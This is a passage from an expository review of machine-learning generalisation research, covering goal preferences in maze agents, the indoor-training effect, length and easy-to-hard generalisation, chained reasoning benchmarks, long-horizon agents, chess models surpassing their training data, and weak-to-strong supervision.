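### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

Whether such an agent gains or loses reward under a shift depends on which goal it learned, and researchers can now partly predict that goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others on two goals in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object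 it reached first.

Training did not specify how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even when the second goal had none of the preferred features. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned little about the new goal's shape.

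Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network of 4.8 million adjustable numbers with a model that has ten. It gives each object a value *v*, calculated from the object's colour and shape. The predicted chance that the agent goes to object A when B is also present is

e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The method then simulates training, adjusting the ten numbers in whichever direction makes the model more likely to reach its training goal. A table of weights, fitted once for all the agents, determines how quickly the model learns each feature and how much a lesson about one feature affects the others. For a model trained only on red crosses, the fitted weights imply that, given a blue cross and a red ring, it would reach the cross about 58% of the time, the ring 9%, and neither in the remaining third.

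The method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, against 77.3% for a version that used only the last training goal. Those figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, and trained each agent once. If the prediction for red crosses is right, that agent would keep much of its reward in a new maze that rewards crosses of any colour, and lose most of it in one that rewards anything red.

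### The Indoor-Training Effect

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on a game without noise can outplay agents trained with noise, even when both are tested on the noisy version. They named the effect after the idea that a tennis player might prepare better for a windy match by practising indoors.

The noise changes the game's *transition function*, the table of probabilities for what happens next. A state is a complete arrangement of the game, such as the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the food. In ordinary Pac-Man, if the player moves right, Pac-Man goes right with certainty, while a ghost may have an equal chance of going up or right. For every possible next state, Bono and colleagues draw a random number δ from a bell curve centred on zero, and calculate

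new probability = (N × p + δ) / (N + sum of all the δs)

where p is the original probability and N is the number of states. Dividing by the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Moves that the rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping across the board, now occasionally happen. Each one has a tiny probability, roughly δ/N, but there are many of them. The team set the width of the bell curve at 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise, and drew fresh noise before each game.

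The experiments used 60 variants of three games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two older methods that store an estimated value for every action in every state in a table rather than using a neural network. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained without noise beat those trained with it at both noise levels, with both learning methods and with two ways of exploring. They also did better on other Pac-Man grids, and as well or better in Pong and Breakout. The effect also appeared with changes other than random noise. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. In Pong, changing how the computer's paddle moved gave a similar result by a smaller margin.

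Bono and colleagues show the gains as learning curves and do not give percentages. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but each average covers 500 agents, so even a small difference can reach that level of significance.

In some variants, the agents trained with noise did better. To find out why, the researchers measured the share of state-action combinations that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. On average, this share was higher in the variants where training with noise did better. Their explanation is that training without noise makes the basics easier to learn, which helps as long as the agent still meets the situations that matter in the noisy game. If it never meets them in training, it will not know how to handle them.

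The evidence for this explanation is modest. The correlation between the share of experience the two agents did not have in common and the advantage of calm training was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. By the paper's definitions, a positive correlation would mean that the advantage grew as the agents' experience diverged, contradicting the explanation. The sign may be an error, since the group averages suggest a negative correlation.

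Bono and colleagues do not report that the agents beat their own training scores. Both kinds of agent scored lower with high noise than with low noise, so an agent trained without noise probably scored lower in the noisy game than in the noise-free one. Measured against the agent's own training score, the same result would probably count as an ordinary drop.

The gain also depends on limited practice. In principle, a table-based agent that explored the noisy game thoroughly and for long enough would find the best strategy for it, and no other training could beat that. The curves had flattened by 1,000 games, but they could still have been well below the best possible score. The researchers repeated the Pac-Man experiments with a neural network, averaging over 50 agents, and report consistent results, but they still list the extension to deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

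### Training that is harder than the test

Robotics engineers often use *domain randomisation*, the opposite of indoor training. They train a controller in a simulator that randomly varies features such as colours, lighting or friction, so that the real world becomes one more variation. Cobbe and colleagues liken their coloured patches to this technique. A controller trained this way might score higher in one stable real setting than its average across the simulated ones, because the real setting is easier than many of them. Only a matched-training comparison could show any further benefit.

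The random actions in CoinRun helped agents, whereas noise in the transition function hindered agents in the Indoor-Training experiments. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that the CoinRun agents had 500 fixed levels to memorise, and random actions made memorised routes less useful. Memorisation was less of a risk on the small grids in the Indoor-Training experiments, so noise may mostly have made the game harder to learn.

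DeepMind trained agents on much more varied games in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the rules of the game. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 games. The agents then played games held out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve. An agent can earn some reward without playing well, and the researchers describe the agents' behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any particular task. For instance, agents would experiment with objects until something produced a reward.

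Stooke and colleagues also gave the trained agent about 30 minutes of further practice on individual new tasks. Its scores rose sharply, while agents that started from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely. Broad experience clearly helped, but the comparison was unequal because the trained agent had already practised an enormous amount.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor called AdA, which can improve during a test. Each task in the new version of XLand may have hidden rules, such as two objects that turn into a third when they touch. AdA gets several tries at a task. Its network no longer changes, but it remembers earlier tries. In one example, it explored, found a solution within seconds, and then refined it. Trained human players adapted at a similar speed.

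AdA's training score is a poor baseline because of how DeepMind chose the training tasks. One selection method discarded tasks the agent seemed unlikely to learn from, including those that were too easy or too hard. Another kept the tasks where the agent's estimated shortfall from the best possible score was largest. The tasks became harder as the agent improved, which held its training score down. A test set chosen without this filtering could easily produce a higher average, even if AdA handled each unfamiliar task worse than a comparable familiar one.

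Varying the number of tries is a better way to test for improvement beyond training. AdA had one to six tries at each training task, and the researchers also tested it with eight and thirteen. If its score on a new task kept rising after the sixth try, it would be using more experience than any training episode had provided. That would count as success in a difficulty comparison where length is measured in tries.

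## Tests on longer and harder problems than those in training

DeepMind's AdA had more tries at some test tasks than at any training task. Many tests of difficulty also lengthen the task, with longer sums, longer chains of reasoning or more actions than in training. Others use questions that are harder for reasons other than length. Success rates usually fall in both kinds of test. To judge a fall, we need to know how far the rate would drop if the network did every step as well as before.

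### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, one mistake ruins it, and a network gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of finishing is

success rate = p^n

If a network gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. An own-score comparison would show a loss of more than 50 percentage points, even though the network is as reliable on the hundredth step as on the first. Small gains in reliability also matter more on long tasks. The success rate falls to one half at about 69 steps if per-step reliability is 99%, but at about 693 steps if it is 99.9%.

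The formula p^n provides a baseline for longer tasks. A score well below it suggests that individual steps become harder as the task gets longer. A score above it may mean that the network corrects some of its mistakes, or that the mistakes are concentrated in a few attempts.

### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a standard test of *length generalisation*, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training. Researchers train a small transformer, the network design behind most language models, to add numbers of up to n digits, then test it on longer ones. The rules of addition are the same at every length, but a plain transformer that gets nearly every sum right within the training range often gets almost none right when the numbers are a few digits longer. Its accuracy on longer numbers depends largely on how the researchers present the sums.

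One design choice that affects performance on longer problems is the *position encoding*. A transformer takes in many symbols at once, so its designers usually attach a code to each symbol to mark its place. If each place has its own learned code and training stops at 20 digits, the code for the 21st place is untrained. McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave digits of the same place value, such as the tens digits of both numbers, the same code. During training they also started the count of places from a random number, so that the higher codes got some training. Networks trained on sums of up to 20 digits then reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

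The order in which a transformer writes the digits of a sum matters because of carrying. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. A transformer that writes from left to right must work out every carry before it writes the first digit. If it writes the units first, each new digit depends on only two digits and one carry, however long the numbers are.

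Writing out the working breaks a long sum into short, familiar steps, but longer sums need more working, and the network has to keep track of where it is. Anil and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that language models given further training on short problems did badly on long ones, whatever the size of the model. Prompting a pretrained model with a few examples that had the steps written out worked far better.

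*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports transformers that could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. Even with the same set-up, however, results varied widely with the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Many rules fit all the short sums, and the training data do not determine which one a network learns.

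### More thinking time and self-made training data

Before there were language models that reasoned at length, researchers tried giving small networks more time on harder problems. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, on short strings of bits, small mazes and easy chess puzzles. On harder versions, the networks solved more problems when they applied the block more times than in training.

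Recurrent networks gave worse answers when run for too many rounds, a problem that Bansal and colleagues (2022) called "overthinking" in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They fed the original problem back in at every round, so that the network could not lose it, and trained in a way that discouraged behaviour specific to a particular round. Networks trained on 32-bit strings could then handle strings 16 times as long (512 bits), though each network had learned only one kind of puzzle.

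Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary transformer and changed its training data instead. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a network helps to produce the data for its own next round of training:

1. The researchers train it on short problems with correct answers.
2. The network answers slightly longer problems.
3. A filter discards suspect answers, such as those that are too short or on which separately trained copies disagree.
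4. The researchers add the remaining answers to the training data, retrain the network and return to step 2.

Repeating this took networks from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. The method works because a network that is reliable at ten digits may still be mostly right at eleven, even if it fails at a hundred. Once it has trained on its own eleven-digit answers, eleven-digit problems are in its training distribution, and it can move on to twelve. Filtering matters because the network trains on any wrong answers the filter misses.

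The final network solves problems ten times longer than those people labelled, but only slightly longer than those in its latest training data, so it went from ten digits to a hundred in small steps. The researchers supplied the longer questions at each step and decided when to move on. The procedure needs no correct answers to the longer problems, but someone, or some program, must pose problems of the right difficulty.

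### Chains of problems

Language models can answer questions far more varied than sums, and researchers can still control the length of a task by chaining questions together. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links mathematics problems so that each one after the first uses a number calculated from the previous answer. For example, if one answer is 12 and the next problem needs the number 20, the model is told to add 8. A model passes only if it gets every answer in the chain right.

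*R-HORIZON* tested 25 reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025, a hard American school competition, but only 24.6% of chains of five problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains (0.873^5). The models often checked their work only within the current problem, or stopped before answering every question.

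How far accuracy falls below the level predicted from independent errors depends on the problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another reasoning model, fell from 93.7% on single AIME 2024 problems to 69.2% on chains of five. Independent errors would have reduced it to 72%, so ordinary compounding explains almost all of the drop. On AIME 2025 it fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, where the prediction is 67%, so compounding explains less than half of that drop.

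These models' training data may have included long chains of reasoning, so the tests do not cleanly compare one length with another. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of the chains during a round of reinforcement learning. They linked primary-school word problems into chains and trained a small language model with three billion parameters, rewarding only a correct final answer. Training began with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time, up to five. The table gives the percentage of chains solved.

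| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, if errors were independent | 82.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 38.9 | 32.2 | 22.1 |
| None, actual | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

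Training on chains of up to five problems raised the success rate from zero to 3.5% on chains of six, and from zero to 2.2% on chains of eight. By the difficulty comparison, this is an extension of ability, though a very unreliable one.

The model trained on chains of at most three problems solved 8.6% of the chains of five, while the model trained only on chains of five solved 1.5%, even though the second model used as much computation as the full curriculum. This is probably because an untrained model solves only about one chain of five in 28, so most attempts earn no reward and teach it very little. An agent trained only on a single hard Procgen level had the same difficulty.

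Motwani and colleagues analyse this in a simplified mathematical model, in which the chance of still being correct after step j is

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

Here p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σ_j represents the extra skills needed at depth j, such as keeping track of earlier answers. If σ_j is 1 at every step, the formula reduces to p^n. Based on the figures in the table, σ_2 rose from about 0.51 before training to 0.79 after the full curriculum, so the model improved mainly at linking two problems rather than at solving either. In the simplified model, if long chains are learned directly, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with their length. With a curriculum it grows only polynomially, because the model is already fairly reliable at each length before it moves to the next.

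Some of the benefit carried over to unchained problems. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. Its scores also rose on logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry. These results don't establish whether such training adds abilities that the base model lacked.

*R-HORIZON* also includes a training experiment with a larger model. Before this training, the model solved 93.6% of single problems from MATH500, a set of competition questions, but only 11.8% of chains of eight. More training on single problems lowered the score on chains of eight to 8.4%, whereas training on chains of two raised it to 21.4%, and on chains of four to 50.6%. After training on chains of four, the model solved 94.6% of single problems, so it would solve about 64% of chains of eight if its errors were independent. Training on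 chains half as long as those in the test therefore removed most of the loss beyond what independent errors would cause.

Training on longer chains worked better in this experiment, whereas training only on the longest chains failed in *H1*. The results probably differ because of how often the models earned a reward. *R-HORIZON* kept only chains with an expected success rate above 25%, so its model had enough correct answers to learn from.

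### Agents on longer tasks

An agent's *horizon* is the number of decisions needed to finish a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes this from the amount of text a model can take in at once. It also differs from the time a person would need for the task, which METR's time horizons measure. Longer tasks usually involve new objects and new kinds of decision as well as more steps, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of length have to keep the objects and kinds of decision the same.

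*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of length by using tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in the number of actions required. Greater length alone made reinforcement learning unstable. Agents struggled to find a successful sequence of actions, and when they did, it was hard to tell which actions had contributed to the success. Shortening the effective horizon, for example by bundling several actions into one or setting intermediate goals, made training more stable. Models trained with shorter horizons also generalised better to longer versions of the tasks.

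Errors can also compound during training. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a situation partly from their own estimate for the next situation, so an error at the end of a long task passes back towards the beginning. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studied agents that learn from recorded behaviour and found that accumulated errors of this kind were associated with poor performance, and that larger networks did not solve the problem.

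Supervised training avoids much of this because it supplies the correct action at every step. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models trained this way on short workflows could complete long ones. Each workflow was a series of operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At every step, the model saw all the tables made so far and two possible operations, and had to issue the right one as a command. Software carried out valid commands and rejected invalid ones, leaving the tables intact. The model could make up to twice as many calls as the workflow required.

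The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these workflows | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Four-step workflows | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Workflows as long as the test | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The model trained on four steps scored perfectly at that length but failed completely at sixteen. Models trained on the same number of example actions, but from the longer workflows, did far better, so the tasks were not too hard for a model of this size.

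Compounding errors cannot account for the collapse, because individual decisions became worse. Nie and colleagues also tested each decision separately, restoring the correct tables beforehand so that no earlier mistake could carry over. From the fifth step onwards, the model trained on four steps chose correctly 68.8% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-step ones.

One reason is that by the twelfth step of a longer workflow, the screen contains many more tables than the model ever saw in training. When the researchers showed only the contents of the table needed next, the same model completed 20 of 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of 20 sixteen-step ones. But this compact view also revealed which table mattered. To check how much that hint contributed, the researchers named the relevant table in both views. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step workflows with all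 the tables visible and 19 of 20 in the compact view, so the hint explains only part of the gain.

The amount of text does not explain the rest, since adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the text but hardly changed the results. Training on long workflows did not guarantee success on them. In all three training runs, models trained on sixteen steps in the compact view completed all 50 test workflows in that view, but none of the same 50 when every table was visible.

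When a model can retry, p^n can underestimate its chance of success. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model with no training on these workflows, chose correctly about 82% of the time from the fifth step onward in a sixteen-step workflow. At that rate, its chance of getting all twelve steps right without a retry is about 9%. It completed 16 of 20 workflows because a rejected command used up only one call. A mistake that deleted a file would be harder to recover from.

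Nie and colleagues also trained the larger model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of simple science experiments. After training only on short tasks, it succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at new short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones. Across short, medium and long tasks, it succeeded in 46 of 90 attempts, compared with 27 for a version trained on a mixture of lengths, even though it chose the reference action less often. Long tasks in ScienceWorld also tend to be of different kinds from short ones, so the lower success rate on long tasks may not be due to their length.

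Training on shorter tasks helps most when an agent has to discover for itself how to succeed. If it seldom earns a reward on longer tasks, it may be able to learn only from shorter ones. Shorter tasks lose this advantage when a teacher supplies every correct action, and in the table workflows, training directly on the longer task worked much better.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A question can be hard without being long, and the questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a podcast interview, discusses how to get AI to perform tasks so hard that people can't tell whether it succeeded. Training on easy questions would be useful here if it prepared a model for hard ones, because people would need to label only the easy ones.

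Hase and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and models with up to 70 billion adjustable numbers. They had seven measures of difficulty. Six came from people or from features of the question, such as school grade, and one came from a model's own loss. They taught models with either easy or hard examples, tested both on hard questions, and calculated

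share recovered = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

If a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, 80% after training on hard examples and 78% after training on easy ones, easy training has recovered 90% of the benefit of hard training. Hase and colleagues usually found a recovery of between 70% and 100%. They also argued that easy data can be the better choice even when only hard questions matter, because hard examples cost more to label and contain more mistakes. Easy training could therefore do better in a matched-training comparison, but partly because its labels are cleaner.

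Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measure of difficulty. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions and applied *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that

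chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

fits the results as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a point higher has a 73% chance. The resulting order hardly changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the models.

This order had little in common with human ratings. For example, a third-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about dams was in the easiest tenth. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with difficulty in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) but not in another (−0.08).

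Kordi and colleagues divided each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time, then tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group improved on other easy questions but got worse on those from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

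The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure success differently. If training on hard questions raises a score from 60% to 62%, and training on easy questions raises it to 61.5%, Hase and colleagues' formula gives 75% recovered, whereas Kordi and colleagues would record a near-zero gain of 1.5 points. Something like this may have happened on ARC, a set of school science questions used in both studies, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group. They also never tested a model on the group it had trained on, so they did not measure how much training on hard questions can improve performance on hard questions.

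Kordi and colleagues suggest that human ratings made earlier results look too good, since a "hard" set chosen by people contains many questions that are easy for models. This is plausible but can't fully explain the difference, because Hase and colleagues also used a measure based on a model's loss. The division into ten groups probably matters too, because it allows much larger differences in difficulty than a division into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues themselves saw the benefit decline when the difference became large enough. The two papers still disagree about how far the benefit of training on easy problems extends, since such training can leave a model worse than it started.

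Judging answers to hard questions may be easier than producing them. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether *reward models*, which score other models' outputs, could pick the better of two responses. Six of their tests move from easy to hard items, in areas including general instructions, code, mathematics and visual pattern puzzles. A task counted as harder if fewer English speakers could judge it. LLaMA-30B, trained on easy pattern puzzles, scored about 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would score 50%.

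Results were weaker on two of the other easy-to-hard tests, on general instructions and on code. Clymer and colleagues included both among the 15 shifts in their final benchmark, which they chose partly because ordinary training generalised poorly across them.

Their main measure, *elicitation*, is a matched-training comparison written as a ratio. It divides the accuracy of a model trained on easy items by the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on hard items. They meant the denominator as an upper limit on what the model can do, and estimated it with the best of several training methods. If a model did better after easy training than after hard training, the result would therefore look like a sign that the estimated limit was too low, rather than a case of upward generalisation.

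## Learners that surpass their teachers

A network that learns by imitation can outperform the people or models it learned from. Chess networks have outplayed the players in their training data, and large language models have outscored the smaller models that labelled their examples. These are among the best-controlled cases of networks surpassing their training source, but most of the tests used the same kind of problem as the training.

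### Chess networks trained on weak players' games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers on games from the chess site Lichess. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The games were given as strings of moves and results, with no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. The researchers rated each network from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set at three strengths.

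The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A 500-point rating advantage gives an expected score of about 95%, so the first network was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model outperforms every expert who produced its data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not achieve this.

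The gain also depended on a setting called *temperature*. The network gives every possible continuation a probability, and at a temperature of 1 it chooses in proportion to those probabilities. A lower temperature favours the more likely continuations, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. If two moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the network plays the first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. The networks surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures and did best at 0.001, where a network almost always plays its top choice.

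Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to evaluate single positions from the weakest network's games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that the network avoided many of the blunders.

### How averaging removes mistakes

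Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

all three right: 0.7³ = 0.343

exactly two right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441

majority right: 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority of the three experts is right 78.4% of the time, although each expert is right only 70% of the time. A model that imitates all three perfectly learns how often they give each answer. At a temperature of 1, it in effect copies a randomly chosen expert and is right 70% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it gives the most common answer and is right 78.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 earns the experts' average reward, which can't exceed the best expert's.

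Taking a majority vote doesn't help if the three experts learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, because the majority is then also right only 70% of the time. If they share only some of their errors, voting helps, but less than it would if all their errors were independent. Suppose all the experts have the same misconception about 20% of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, and the majority of three is right 76.6% of the time. As more experts are added, the majority's accuracy would approach 100% if all errors were independent, but this group's could never exceed 80%.

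Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the network that failed. Players rated up to 1000 make varied mistakes, so their combined choice resembles the play of someone better, whereas players nearer 1500 vary less. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. This evidence is indirect, since most middle-game positions occur only once and stronger players may also agree more because they find the same good moves.

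It is doubtful whether any of this happened out of distribution, even though almost every chess position is new after about 15 moves and the networks faced an engine instead of a weak human. A new position in a familiar game is much like a new example from the same source, and the theory assumes that test conditions match those in training. Zhang and colleagues themselves deny that the effect is evidence of solutions no human expert could devise.

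### A student that stayed behind its teacher

Averaging does not help a learner surpass a single teacher that rarely errs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and used Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained transformers to predict these estimates directly from the position, then had them play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without any search.

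In a tournament among chess programs, the largest transformer was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. With that rating gap, the student would score about 9% of the points in games against its teacher. The student solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and the teacher solved 99.8%. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so the student kept most of its teacher's skill in new positions but did not exceed it. Larger networks came closer to the teacher, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether even larger ones would match it.

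The same student's rating of 2895 against people on Lichess can't be compared with its teacher's 2711, because the two ratings come from different groups of opponents. Against other programs on Lichess, the student was rated 2299 and the teacher 2713. The ratings in *Transcendence* have a milder form of this problem, since the limits of 1000, 1300 and 1500 came from human players' ratings, while the networks' ratings came from games against an engine.

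### Three routes past a group of experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates. The researchers tested each with a large collection of invented facts, so that no model could know the answers from earlier training. They trained language models on short texts about these facts, written by simulated experts and sometimes false.

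*Denoising* is the averaging described above. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. This is possible because a question such as where a person was born has many wrong answers. About 20 experts name the right town, while the other 80 scatter their answers among the alternatives. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%.

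*Selection* works even when the people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions, provided that they write about it less than those who do. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, and a doctor the reverse. On an even mix of questions each scores 70%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor 80% of the text about medicine, a model that reproduces the text in these proportions scores

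0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

on both subjects, without lowering the temperature. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the expert's share of the text about it. The better expert on a question must, on balance, also be the one who writes more about it. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to what they knew.

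*Generalisation* is the only route where the test questions lie outside everything the experts wrote about. One expert might know who employs a certain person, and another might know where that employer is based. Neither can name the city where the person's employer is based. A model trained on both experts' texts has the necessary facts but has never seen them combined.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 combined questions that one expert could answer alone. On combinations that no single expert could answer, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies based on which words occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised its accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised accuracy above 60%, but they point out that this turns the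 task back into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knew.

The 34% is a real but modest gain over the teachers on unseen questions. Every expert would have scored zero by design, and the model had practised the format of the questions. The model also scored far lower on these questions than on the single facts, which it recalled almost perfectly.

### Strong students with weak teachers

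In the experiments so far, the student's advantage came from having many teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave a large language model one small model as its teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
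2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score serves as the ceiling.

The main measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or 50%. Hase and colleagues used a formula of the same form to compare easy and hard training data.

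Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
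| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions but less of it on chess. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, adding a loss term that rewarded the student for favouring its own confident answers raised the median recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the project, places the resulting model's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and notes that the method did not work on the preference data. In chess, it helped to use a chain of intermediate models, each labelling examples for the next. This resembles the addition experiment in which transformers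 labelled slightly longer sums for themselves, except that here the model grows while the problems stay the same.

The students copied some of the teachers' mistakes, and agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Stopping training at the ideal moment gave better results than training to the end, because with further training the students learned the teachers' errors. Larger students agreed with their teachers less, even though they had more capacity to memorise the labels.

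### What the student already knew

An obvious explanation is that the students had learned the tasks in pretraining, and the weak labels only indicated which task to perform. Burns and colleagues largely accept this. They say the teacher draws out abilities the strong model already has, and concede that questions like those in their science test probably appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data. Their results could therefore overstate how well weak labels would work for abilities that never appear in such data.

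To test for this, they repeated the experiment with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student used DINO, a network pretrained on images without labels. A simple classifier trained on DINO's output with AlexNet's labels recovered 40% to 60% of the gap. Because DINO's pretraining included no labels, it can't have memorised the answers. But it had already learned to represent images in a way that made the classes easy to separate, so much of the necessary competence was present before the student was trained on AlexNet's labels.

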